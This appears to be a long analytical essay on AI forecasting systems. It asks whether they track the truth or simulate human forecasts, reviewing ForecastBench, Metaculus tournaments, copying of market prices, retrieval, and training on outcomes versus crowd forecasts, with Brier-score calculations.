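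Knowing everyone's forecast, not just the average, raises the limit. The same derivation works with the full list of forecasts in place of h, so the best achievable forecast becomes the probability of the outcome given that list. A crowd average of 20% could come from twenty people who all say 20%, or nineteen who say 16% and one who says 96%. If past questions show that a lone confident dissenter usually has inside knowledge, OpenAI is much more likely to file in the second case. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that differences between forecasters often come more from what they know than from noise, so the spread can help predict the outcome.

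Even the full list of forecasts leaves out the evidence behind them. Five forecasts of 60% look the same whether the forecasters read the same article or five different ones, but their written comments would show which. A system that also knows the comments can do better than one that knows only the list. The more a system knows about what people think and why, the closer its best possible forecast comes to the best that anyone could make from human knowledge.

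The limit also assumes the system has no other information about the outcome. A simulator that works from the news, without seeing the crowd forecast, can sometimes do better than the limit allows. Suppose most of the crowd misreads a press release and forecasts too high a probability, and nobody could have predicted the misreading. Because the mistake was unpredictable, the simulator's best guess at the crowd's forecast leaves it out and is more accurate than the crowd's actual forecast. If such shared, unpredictable mistakes are typically five percentage points, a perfect simulator's score improves on the crowd's by up to 0.0025, and on the recalibrated crowd's by less.

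Beating a recalibrated crowd forecast is still much stronger evidence than beating individual experts. Doing so requires information that the crowd forecast lacks, and statistical tests can look for that information. A few unpredictable misreadings could not easily explain a large, lasting advantage.

### Which human does the system simulate?

"It only simulates human belief" can mean several things, depending on whose belief the AI simulates. The table orders the possible targets from easiest to hardest to beat, assuming each is more accurate than the one before.

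| Simulated human | Accuracy to expect | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | The expert's score, or slightly better if the simulator leaves out noise | The expert's habits and gaps in knowledge |
| The crowd | About the crowd's score | Forecasts often too close to 50%, and whatever most members overlook |
| The recalibrated crowd | About the score of r(h) | Good calibration, but no way to separate questions on which the crowd gives the same forecast |
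| A skilled human with a month and every document | Probably better than people in present tournaments, by an unknown amount | Mistakes that survive long study, and patterns too large for one person to find |
| An ideal human reasoner | The best score the evidence allows | None except bad luck |

Researchers can measure the targets down to the recalibrated crowd. They can collect the human forecasts, apply the correction and compare the system's accuracy and errors with the result.

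A simulator of a skilled human who has a month and every document is harder to distinguish from a truth-tracker. A simulator of ordinary superforecasters ignores the untranslated article about OpenAI's filing, because those forecasters have not seen it. But a person with every document would have read it, so a simulator of that person forecasts 60%, the same as a truth-tracker.

Some differences remain, because a month is not enough time to find every pattern in millions of records, and people keep some of their habits of judgment however long they work. Cunningham imagines a language model that learns from astronomical observations and picks up a cycle no astronomer has noticed. A forecasting system that relied on a pattern like that would go beyond even this well-informed person.

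Testing the claim directly would take one forecaster more than 80 years, because detecting an average advantage of 0.0025 took about a thousand questions in the earlier example, and each question would take a month. A shorter study could give people an hour, a day or a week per question and see how quickly their forecasts stop improving, but the result for a month would then be an extrapolation.

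If the simulated human is an ideal reasoner, comparing forecasts cannot distinguish the simulator from a truth-tracker. Baron and colleagues define the best judgment as the one produced by whatever process gets the best expected score from the available information. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* similarly defines an event forecast as the probability of the outcome given the information available beforehand. Neither definition depends on who does the reasoning, so an ideal human with the same information as the system would answer E(y | s), and so would a truth-tracker and a simulator of that human.

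### Can any result count against simulation?

A critic can fairly complain that the simulation hypothesis can be adjusted to fit any result. When a system beats individual experts, a defender of the hypothesis can say that it simulates the crowd. If it beats the crowd too, the defender can say that it simulates a recalibrated crowd, and then an unusually well-informed person. If the simulated human can have any evidence and make no mistakes, no forecast could show that the system isn't simulating one.

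Someone who wants to defend a testable version has to settle several things before seeing the results:

- whose forecasts the system predicts, and whether it predicts one person's or a group's
- what those people have read and how long they have
- whether the prediction includes a correction for past errors, and which questions that correction comes from
- how closely the system should match the human forecasts
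- how large an advantage over them would refute the claim.

For example, a defender could take the median forecast of ten superforecasters who have one day and the same news summaries, correct it using last year's outcomes, and claim that a system typically predicts the corrected median to within five percentage points. This claim could easily be false, since the system might typically differ from the corrected median by 15 points or be far more accurate than it. The defender may then propose a better-informed target, but needs new questions to test it.

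The truth-tracking hypothesis must also be testable. Its defender could blame any bad forecast on the limits of what the system can infer. If the system repeats a common human error, for example, the defender could say that the error may have been in the text it learned from. A useful version of the hypothesis would specify questions on which the system should forecast more accurately than skilled people.

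A defender of simulation could also reply that two systems can make identical forecasts but compute them differently. One might work out what an ideal reasoner would believe and report that belief, while the other works out the chance of the event directly. Aitchison and colleagues make the related point that AI models with highly correlated forecasts may use different reasoning to reach similar probabilities.

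Cunningham describes how one model could both repeat human predictions and make better ones. Suppose a model has learned to predict the position of Venus better than astronomers can. If it is asked in ordinary words where Venus will be on June 16, it might give the astronomers' answer, because that is how people answer such questions. If it is instead given the start of an observation record for June 16 to complete, it might give its own, more accurate position. This is a thought experiment, and Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way. But it shows how a model could contain a better estimate than the one it reports, and how the estimate it gives could depend on the wording of the request.

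So the reply is correct, and the difference can matter in practice wherever the simulated person's opinion departs from the evidence. If the simulated person is an ideal reasoner, their opinion never does, and only a study of the system's internal calculations, not its tournament scores, could show whether it represents a person's beliefs on the way to its answer.

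## How close are AI systems to the best human forecasters?

The best AI systems now score about as well as the best human forecasters in tournaments. Metaculus's professional forecasters clearly beat a team of bots in three of the four comparisons it ran in 2024 and 2025, but their lead in 2026 has been small enough to be due to chance. In the latest comparison, from summer 2026, they finished only slightly ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Its claim that AI has reached parity therefore still depends on human forecasts from 2024.

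Several earlier claims of parity relied on backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened while its builders try to keep the outcomes from it. In 2024, Phan and colleagues tested a system this way on 177 Metaculus questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.0999 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. Correcting the system's forecasts for over- or underconfidence improved its score to 0.0934, but the crowd's forecasts did not get the same correction. *AI forecasting in 2026* also suggests that search results may have leaked some outcomes, and it raises similar doubts about a backtest in which a later system, the AIA Forecaster, narrowly beat superforecasters. Live tournaments avoid such leaks because forecasts are made before the outcomes are known.

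### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. The top systems had improved by about 0.015 points in a year. At that rate, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Superforecasters expected parity to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites a survey in which their median answer was that AI would beat their benchmark score by 2028.

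In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched the best human forecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. Bastani and colleagues describe a version of Cassi's system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model produce the final answer. xAI's earlier entry simply gave its Grok model search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts.

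The Institute calculated a p-value for each system, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and none of these was close to that.

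AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions and admits a system after about ten days, placed 17 entries above the superforecasters. The Institute suggests that language models have an advantage on dataset questions because they can quickly look up large amounts of data and work out base rates.

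All these comparisons depend on an adjustment for question difficulty, because the superforecasters and the newest systems had no questions in common. As a simplified example, suppose an older model scored 0.12 on the 2024 questions and 0.14 on the 2026 questions. If the superforecasters scored 0.09 on the first set and a new system scored 0.11 on the second, both did 0.03 better than the older model, so they count as equally accurate.

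This reasoning assumes that the older model did worse in 2026 because the questions were harder. But *AI forecasting in 2026* cites evidence that models forecast less accurately as their training data ages. If the older model did worse only because its training data was out of date, the adjustment would give the new system too much credit. The Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

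### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems match the best human forecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and companies, so it would lose business if cheap AI systems could do the same work. But most of its objections concern the design of the benchmark, which anyone can examine.

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures some of the benefit of a group but not what people learn by discussing a question. Even if AI systems have caught up with the 2024 median, they may still trail a team of superforecasters who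 debate and revise their forecasts.

Good Judgment also argues that some market questions are really dataset questions. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can start both from a long numerical record, so success on them is weak evidence of good judgment about unusual political events. Good Judgment adds that nobody has checked whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repeat market prices.

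Another objection, raised by one superforecaster in the survey, is that with enough attempts some system will eventually pass the human score by chance. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August. If just 20 of them were each less accurate than the superforecasters by one standard error of the comparison, each would have about a 16% chance of finishing ahead through luck. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one of them finished ahead would be 97%.

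Systems often answer the same questions, so their luck is correlated and the real chance is lower. But shared luck also makes the 17 entries in the preliminary ranking less impressive than they look. If the superforecasters happened to do unusually badly in their one round, every system would look better by comparison.

Good Judgment cites some evidence from a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system forecast about as well as the market, and its written explanations cited market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s and the AI system's was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored best. However, if the true chance was 92%, their forecast was worse than the market's, even though a forecast of 100% would score better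 92% of the time. The central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year, too few to show much about who forecasts them best.

### What the hypotheses predict for ForecastBench

Either a truth-tracker about as skilled as the superforecasters or a human-belief simulator that closely predicts their median would produce the July results. The January gap of 0.017 was large enough to allow a typical imitation error of about 13 percentage points, if the imitation errors were unrelated to the superforecasters' own errors. Under the simulation hypothesis, a smaller gap requires closer imitation, unless the simulator gains accuracy by leaving out human noise. The July comparison is too uncertain to show how small the imitation error would have to be.

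A large AI lead on dataset questions would be harder to explain as simulation of the 2024 superforecasters. They had limited time to analyse each data series, and a faithful simulator would reproduce the mistakes this caused. The 17 entries are weak evidence of such a lead, but the Institute cautions that many confidence intervals overlap and that the results are more consistent with AI systems matching the superforecasters than beating them.

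### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

FutureEval answers some of Good Judgment's objections because people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professionals had three days to forecast each of 99 questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots could not see the forecasts or the discussion. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half before each question closed.

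Metaculus then compared the ten professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their scores on the other questions in the tournament, so a bot could not earn a place through luck on the 99 shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on a question was

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

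where ln is the natural logarithm and both probabilities refer to the outcome that actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

Metaculus has published six of these comparisons. The summer interval in the table is a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
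|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6 |

A score of −20.03 means that where the professionals gave 50% to what later happened, the bots typically gave about 41%, while a score of −1.25 means they gave 49.4%. The bots clearly improved between the middle of 2025 and spring 2026. The further change from spring to summer is too small to count as progress (p = 0.784).

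Individual rankings favour the professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. In summer only four did, though professionals still took six of the top ten places. A bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are chosen. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

Both hypotheses can account for this series. The models may have become better at working out what will happen, or better at predicting what a professional would say. A simulator of the professionals should approach zero from below as its imitation improves, and the scores since 2025 fit that. A truth-tracker that keeps improving should also reach zero, but then rise above it. Two seasons near zero are too few to tell whether the bots have levelled off.

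Even fairly rough imitation would fit the spring result. Suppose the professionals correctly give OpenAI a 20% chance of filing, while an imitator says 25%. The imitator scores −6.5 if OpenAI does not file and 22.3 if it does. The average is 0.8 × (−6.5) + 0.2 × 22.3, or about −0.7. An imitator that said 30% would average about −2.6. Both averages are inside the spring interval.

People may also be learning from the models. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals use language models in their work, and cites a 991-person experiment in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. If professionals sometimes follow a model's reasoning, their forecasts will resemble the bots' forecasts even if the bots aren't simulating professionals. Using models also makes the human standard harder to beat than it was in 2024.

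### Why the professionals could win more often without scoring much better

In spring, the professionals beat the bot team on 64% of the questions, yet the average score was close to zero because, according to Metaculus, many of the bots' wins were larger than the professionals' wins. Two equally accurate teams could produce the same numbers, so they don't show that the professionals understood most questions better or that the bots made up the difference with a few lucky guesses.

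Suppose that on every question the professionals forecast 31%, the bots forecast 41%, and the true chance is 36%, so both are off by five percentage points. The professionals score about 15.7 points higher when the event doesn't happen, which is 64% of the time, and the bots score about 28 points higher when it does. Over many questions these differences cancel out almost exactly, even though the professionals score higher on nearly two-thirds of the questions.

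The bots' forecasts in this example stay closer to 50%. On its own, this pattern doesn't favour either hypothesis. A truth-tracker would produce it if it had found less evidence than the professionals and made its forecasts properly cautious to reflect that, and a simulator would produce it by averaging several answers a professional might give.

The 64% is probably not due to chance, though. If each team were equally likely to win any given question, a split at least as lopsided as 63 to 36 would occur only about 1% of the time. The bots and the professionals therefore seem to differ in some regular way, which counts against the bots reproducing the professionals' forecasts almost exactly. The split doesn't rule out a simulator whose forecasts are slightly too close to 50%.

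The bots led by 3.47 points on questions that asked for a number, such as the average price of petrol. They trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus gives these figures little weight, because only 27 questions asked for a number and only nine were multiple choice.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots together. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas who estimates he spent less than 150 hours building it. The questions covered subjects like the price of oil and an outbreak of hantavirus, and entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest.

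With about fifty questions, luck would have a large effect on who finishes first. The spring FutureEval scores give a rough idea of its size. The best bot came tenth in the ranking of individuals, averaging 20.5 points over 94 questions on a scale where zero is the average participant. Its 95% interval was about six points either way, and over fifty questions that would widen to about eight. The professional in first place was less than five points ahead of the bot. Fifty questions can therefore show that a forecaster is much better than average, but they can't reliably separate first place from tenth.

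The number of entrants is also misleading because few of them forecast most of the questions. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, inside the top 3%. Only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, in the lower half. A bot can answer every question and revise its forecasts daily with little effort, which gives it an advantage over people who forecast in their spare time.

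The bots that placed first, second and fifth still did impressively, because they also finished ahead of nearly all the regular participants. But the people they beat were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. In Telling the Future, De Neufville compares recent Cup results to exhibition matches and does not think they prove that AI forecasters are as good as humans.

A good simulator could also have done well. Metaculus's community forecast is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. According to Metaculus, it has ranked among the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. A bot that predicted this median closely would beat most individuals, and with some luck it could win a short tournament. The Cup result shows that the leading bots are good forecasters, but it doesn't show whether they simulate human forecasts or track the truth, because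 we would expect a capable system of either kind to rank high.

### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, cites ForecastBench and the Cup to support its claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. This fairly describes the rankings, but a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because a tournament with very few questions would almost never produce a significant gap, even between forecasters of very different skill.

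To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, researchers first decide how large a gap would matter, then use enough questions to rule out a gap of that size. The spring FutureEval interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. This is consistent with the bots typically giving anything from 47.6% to 51.2% to outcomes that later happened and that the professionals had put at 50%. For this reason, Metaculus warns that the result "should not be confused with a tie". Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen seasons of the same size.

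AI systems that match the best human forecasters on one kind of question may not match them on another. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens first, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Newer systems have probably improved, but the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted still thought they were worse than top superforecasters.

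Suppose that better data did confirm parity. How much this should change anyone's mind about the two hypotheses depends on how strongly each predicted it. In the form of odds,

odds of truth-tracking after the result = odds before × (chance of parity for a truth-tracker / chance of parity for a simulator)

Suppose someone thinks AI systems are equally likely to be tracking the truth or simulating professional forecasters. They expect a skilled truth-tracker to match the professionals' score 60% of the time and a close simulator to do so 75% of the time, because a simulator's score must stay near theirs while a truth-tracker's could be much better or worse. If the systems do match the professionals, the odds of truth-tracking fall from 1 to 0.8, which lowers its probability from 50% to 44%. If the two figures were swapped, the probability would rise to 56%. The figures are guesses, but any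 similar pair would change the probability only slightly, and parity wouldn't show that the systems are simulators either way.

A large lead for the bots would be more informative. Suppose they beat the professionals by 20 points, the same margin by which they lost in the second quarter of 2025. If a system that tracks the truth had a 10% chance of such a lead and one that simulates the professionals had a 1% chance, the probability that the bots track the truth would rise from 50% to 91%.

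## How does human opinion enter a forecasting system?

Human opinion can reach a forecasting system through its prompt, the documents it retrieves and its training. A system can use human forecasts without being a simulator. If a truth-tracker reads that a market price implies a 20% chance of OpenAI filing, it may move its own estimate towards 20%, because market prices are usually good evidence.

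### Prices in the prompt

The most direct way is to include the human forecast in the prompt. ForecastBench's organisers write each set of questions about ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. They also record a freeze value for each question. For a market question, this is the market price or crowd forecast on the day they write the set. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a question about the Cavendish banana had a freeze value of 0.48, the Metaculus community's forecast on 12 July 2024. For a dataset question, the freeze value is a measurement rather than an opinion, such as a temperature of 17.95°C at Abbeville.

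The organisers give freeze values to some of the models they test and withhold them from others. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led all the language models on market questions, including several newer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. The Institute concluded that several models "simply copy" the prices. Models without prices were improving faster on market questions than models with them, by 0.036 Brier points a year against 0.015, perhaps because a model that copies a good price has little room to improve.

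These models had no access to news, while the traders who set the prices did. A model trying to predict what will actually happen would therefore also stay close to the price, so copying it doesn't show that a model is only simulating human belief.

### How much is the price worth?

Dominus calculated in a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, what a forecaster would score by submitting the freeze value unchanged. ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The table shows results for market questions as of 11 August 2026, with the Brier score each index value implies.

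| Forecaster | Brier Index | Implied Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Freeze value, unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The two rows for ForecastBench's own models come from matched runs, in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the price. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the price caused the improvement. But the models would have scored better by repeating the price, so their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse on balance.

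The improvement is about 0.13 Brier points. In Karger and colleagues' original results, access to the price improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions by only 0.026, but Claude had less room to improve because it was the best of the models that forecast without the price. Based on the figures in the table, copying the price would achieve about 87% of the superforecasters' improvement over always forecasting 50%.

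Dominus also tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none were significantly more accurate. The tests used the market price on the day forecasts were due, although the post describes it as the price that forecasters "were handed". The due-date price was ten days newer than the freeze value, the price given in the prompt, and had a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the freeze value. Someone who copied the freeze value would therefore trail the due-date price by about 0.008 on average, so some of the 442 entries may have matched or beaten the price in their prompt. On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries score above 70.93. Dominus did not test whether those leads were significant, and some entrants may have looked up a newer price.

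Before the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) beat the due-date price. Luck alone would produce about two such results. Dominus argues that these two deserve separate treatment because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the obvious standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute singled out its system for ranking so high, probably on many of the same questions.

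### Resemblance is not proof of copying

Several leading entries make forecasts close to the market price. One anonymous entry is within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts, and another on 58%. Dominus warns that this doesn't reveal how those systems work, because their builders have not published their prompts. The systems might use the freeze value or look up a newer price.

An AI system and a market might also reach similar forecasts independently. About half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If a question asks whether an obscure candidate will win an election next week, the market price may be 1%, and anyone who has read the news may give the same forecast. Agreement on such questions is weak evidence of copying. Close agreement on questions priced near 40% would be stronger evidence, because competent forecasters often disagree on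 those.

According to Dominus, the superforecasters' question set also included the market price for all 90 market questions, and some of them mentioned it in their written reasons. One thought a price of 36% was "about right", and another moved their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. About halfway through the nine-day exercise, the superforecasters could also read each other's forecasts and reasons. Their median forecast on market questions is therefore partly a revised market price, as an AI system's forecast may be. The Institute found that the best AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters, but both could have owed some of their accuracy to the same traders.

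Some researchers deliberately give models the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether companies would mention particular words in earnings calls. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when their instructions treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, particularly when the market was uncertain. Combining these forecasts with the market probability improved the results further. Such a system starts from human belief, and the model adjusts it.

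### Opinion in the documents a system retrieves

Human opinion can still enter a forecast when the market price is hidden, because most leading systems search for information before they forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a capable model could find the relevant prediction market without any prompting, and the AI system in the *Financial Times* backtest cited market prices.

News articles also mix facts with expectations. An article might include the fact that OpenAI has hired banks to prepare a share offering, along with analysts' forecast that it will file by the summer. Once a program has summarised the article, both are in the forecasting system's prompt. The system could then make a good forecast by working out what hiring the banks implies, or by repeating what the analysts expect.

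*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical early version of this process. A language model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries, and news services return articles. Another model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarises the useful ones. For an election, the simplest queries are for polls, while the smaller questions lead to articles on campaign funds, the economy and world events.

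Pollsters can ask voters whom they will vote for or whom they expect to win. Answers to the first question are evidence about the voters' own later actions, which decide the election. Answers to the second are forecasts. A truth-tracker would need the first kind of answer even if it ignored everyone else's predictions.

Retrieval improves forecasts. In Halawi and colleagues' tests, news improved an unmodified GPT-4 model's Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found that five short passages from news articles improved various models' accuracy by 9% to 18%. They describe retrieval as a source of new evidence or "competing viewpoints". Neither experiment measured how much of the improvement came from new evidence and how much came from viewpoints.

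Researchers could test how much a model depends on the predictions in the articles by removing them, leaving the facts, and asking the same questions again. A rougher method would compare sources that contain different amounts of opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave models current information from either revisions to Wikipedia articles or news summaries. Wikipedia probably contains fewer predictions than the news, so a model that forecast equally well with either source would seem to depend less on predictions.

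Retrieved articles can also repeat the same opinion. If ten articles quote the same analyst's forecast, a system that counts it ten times will be too confident. A simulator of people who read those articles might copy their overconfidence, whereas a truth-tracker should count the forecast once if the articles reveal the shared source.

### Training on human forecasts

Trainers can use human forecasts as a model's training target. If they reward the model for minimising the squared distance between its forecast and a human forecast, its best answer is the simulator's, E(h | s). If they use the outcome instead of the human forecast, its best answer is the truth-tracker's, E(y | s). The two kinds of training can use the same model, questions and articles, and differ only in the number the trainers compare the forecast with.

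Outcomes can take months or years to be known, so trainers may be tempted to reward a model for matching the current market price instead. The model would then be rewarded for predicting traders' opinions, even if everyone involved described the task as predicting the future.

Halawi and colleagues used both outcomes and human forecasts to build training data for their system. They ran the system many times on past questions, with different prompts and articles, and collected 73,632 written forecasts. They kept the 13,253 that scored better than the human crowd and were within 15 percentage points of the crowd's forecast. For each of these, they set the target halfway between the system's number and the crowd's. They then trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent examples.

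Suppose the crowd gives OpenAI a 20% chance of filing, and the system answers 10%, 30% and 60% on different attempts. If OpenAI files, both 30% and 60% beat the crowd. The researchers' rule discards the 60%, because it is 40 points from the crowd, and turns the 30% into a target of 25%. If OpenAI doesn't file, only the 10% beats the crowd, and the target is 15%. No target can be more than 7.5 points from the human forecast.

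The researchers kept the chosen forecasts close to the crowd's because choosing forecasts with hindsight can make a model overconfident. Suppose the correct probability is 20% and the system answers 10% and 30% equally often. Choosing with hindsight keeps the 30% forecast when the event happens, which is 20% of the time, and the 10% forecast otherwise. The chosen forecasts then average 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%, which is too low. If the crowd's forecast is 20%, averaging each chosen forecast with it raises the average to 17%, so human opinion partly corrects the error.

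The extra training improved the whole system's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, while the crowd scored 0.149. The models are now old, but the method shows why "trained on outcomes" can be a misleading description. It used outcomes to choose which forecasts to keep, but it also used the crowd's forecasts to keep the training targets close to human opinion.

### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning can leave human forecasts out of the reward. Trainers ask a model about an event that happened after its training cutoff, let it answer several times and score each answer against the outcome. They then adjust the model to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely.

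A single outcome is a crude guide to whether a forecast was right. If a model's answers about whether OpenAI will file range from 10% to 40% and the company doesn't file, the 10% answer scores best, and training pushes the model's forecasts down even if 30% was right. If the company had filed, training would have pushed them up. Over many similar questions, these pushes balance when the model's forecast matches how often such events happen.

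Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model directly on outcomes, using questions from a prediction market and related news headlines. It matched or surpassed the accuracy of leading models such as OpenAI's o1, and its calibration improved greatly. Halawi and colleagues had worried that this kind of training could harm calibration, but evidently it doesn't have to.

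Chandak and colleagues avoided prediction markets for most of their questions. They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into forecasting questions, and kept roughly 52,000 after filtering. The same method, applied to a later article, produced a question about who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model has to name a person and state a probability q that the name is right. Its reward is

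1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong

The part in brackets and the penalty −q² are a version of the Brier score, and the extra 1 rewards a correct answer. With the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct but unlikely guess earned very little. Adding the 1 reduced this to about 4%. The researchers also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and scored them with the Brier part only.

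They applied this training to Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b. It also improved on Metaculus questions, although a few larger models still did better. These comparisons show that the training worked, but because they are mainly with other models, they can't show whether it moved the model's forecasts closer to those of skilled people or further away.

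In 2026, the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with the Brier score as the reward. Mantic's account appears in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines, which sells the training service Mantic used. On questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Always answering 50% scores 0 on this scale, and perfect foresight scores 100. The increase means that the probability the model typically gave to what actually happened rose from 65% to 69%.

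Mantic's agents gather information before each forecast. For a question about a US attack on Venezuela, for example, they look for reports of a military build-up and statements by President Trump. Training improved the score by 7 points with this research and Mantic's forecasting tools, but by only 3 points without them.

The improvement may be somewhat inflated because the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but it could have learned from later training questions how some of the same events turned out.

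Most of the successful tournament systems had no such training. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that the best approach so far had been to give research to general-purpose models that, to its knowledge, nobody had trained specifically to forecast. This may be changing, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that the company Torchcast held the top three places in the preliminary ranking with a combination of commercial models and models it had trained itself.

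### The reward for leaving human opinion

Outcome training rewards a system for departing from human opinion wherever people are predictably wrong. The size of that reward follows from the Brier score. Let p be the best probability available from the system's evidence, including the human forecast h, and let y be the outcome. The human forecast's error is

h − y = (h − p) + (p − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all questions produces a cross term, 2E[(h − p)(p − y)]. It is zero because p already uses all the evidence, so nothing in that evidence, including h, can predict whether p will turn out too high or too low. This leaves

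E(h − y)² − E(p − y)² = E(p − h)²

The left side is how much better the best forecast scores than the human one. The right side is the average squared distance between the two forecasts. This distance can't be negative and is zero only if people already give the best forecast every time. If the system has to estimate the human forecast, the same result holds with that estimate in place of h.

In principle, outcome training favours a truth-tracker. No forecast earns a higher expected reward than p, and a simulator loses reward wherever it reproduces a human error it could have predicted. But because errors are squared, the loss is small when human forecasts are good. The table illustrates this with the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 from October 2025. The last column shows the share of the possible improvement over a constant 50% forecast that the human forecast already achieves.

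| Typical human error, relative to p | Extra reward per question for p | Share already earned by the human forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 98.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 81% |

If skilled people's forecasts are typically five percentage points from the best forecast, a system that predicts those people's forecasts perfectly has an expected squared error only 0.0025 higher per question than the best forecast. Nobody knows the typical gap for superforecasters, because nobody can observe the best forecast.

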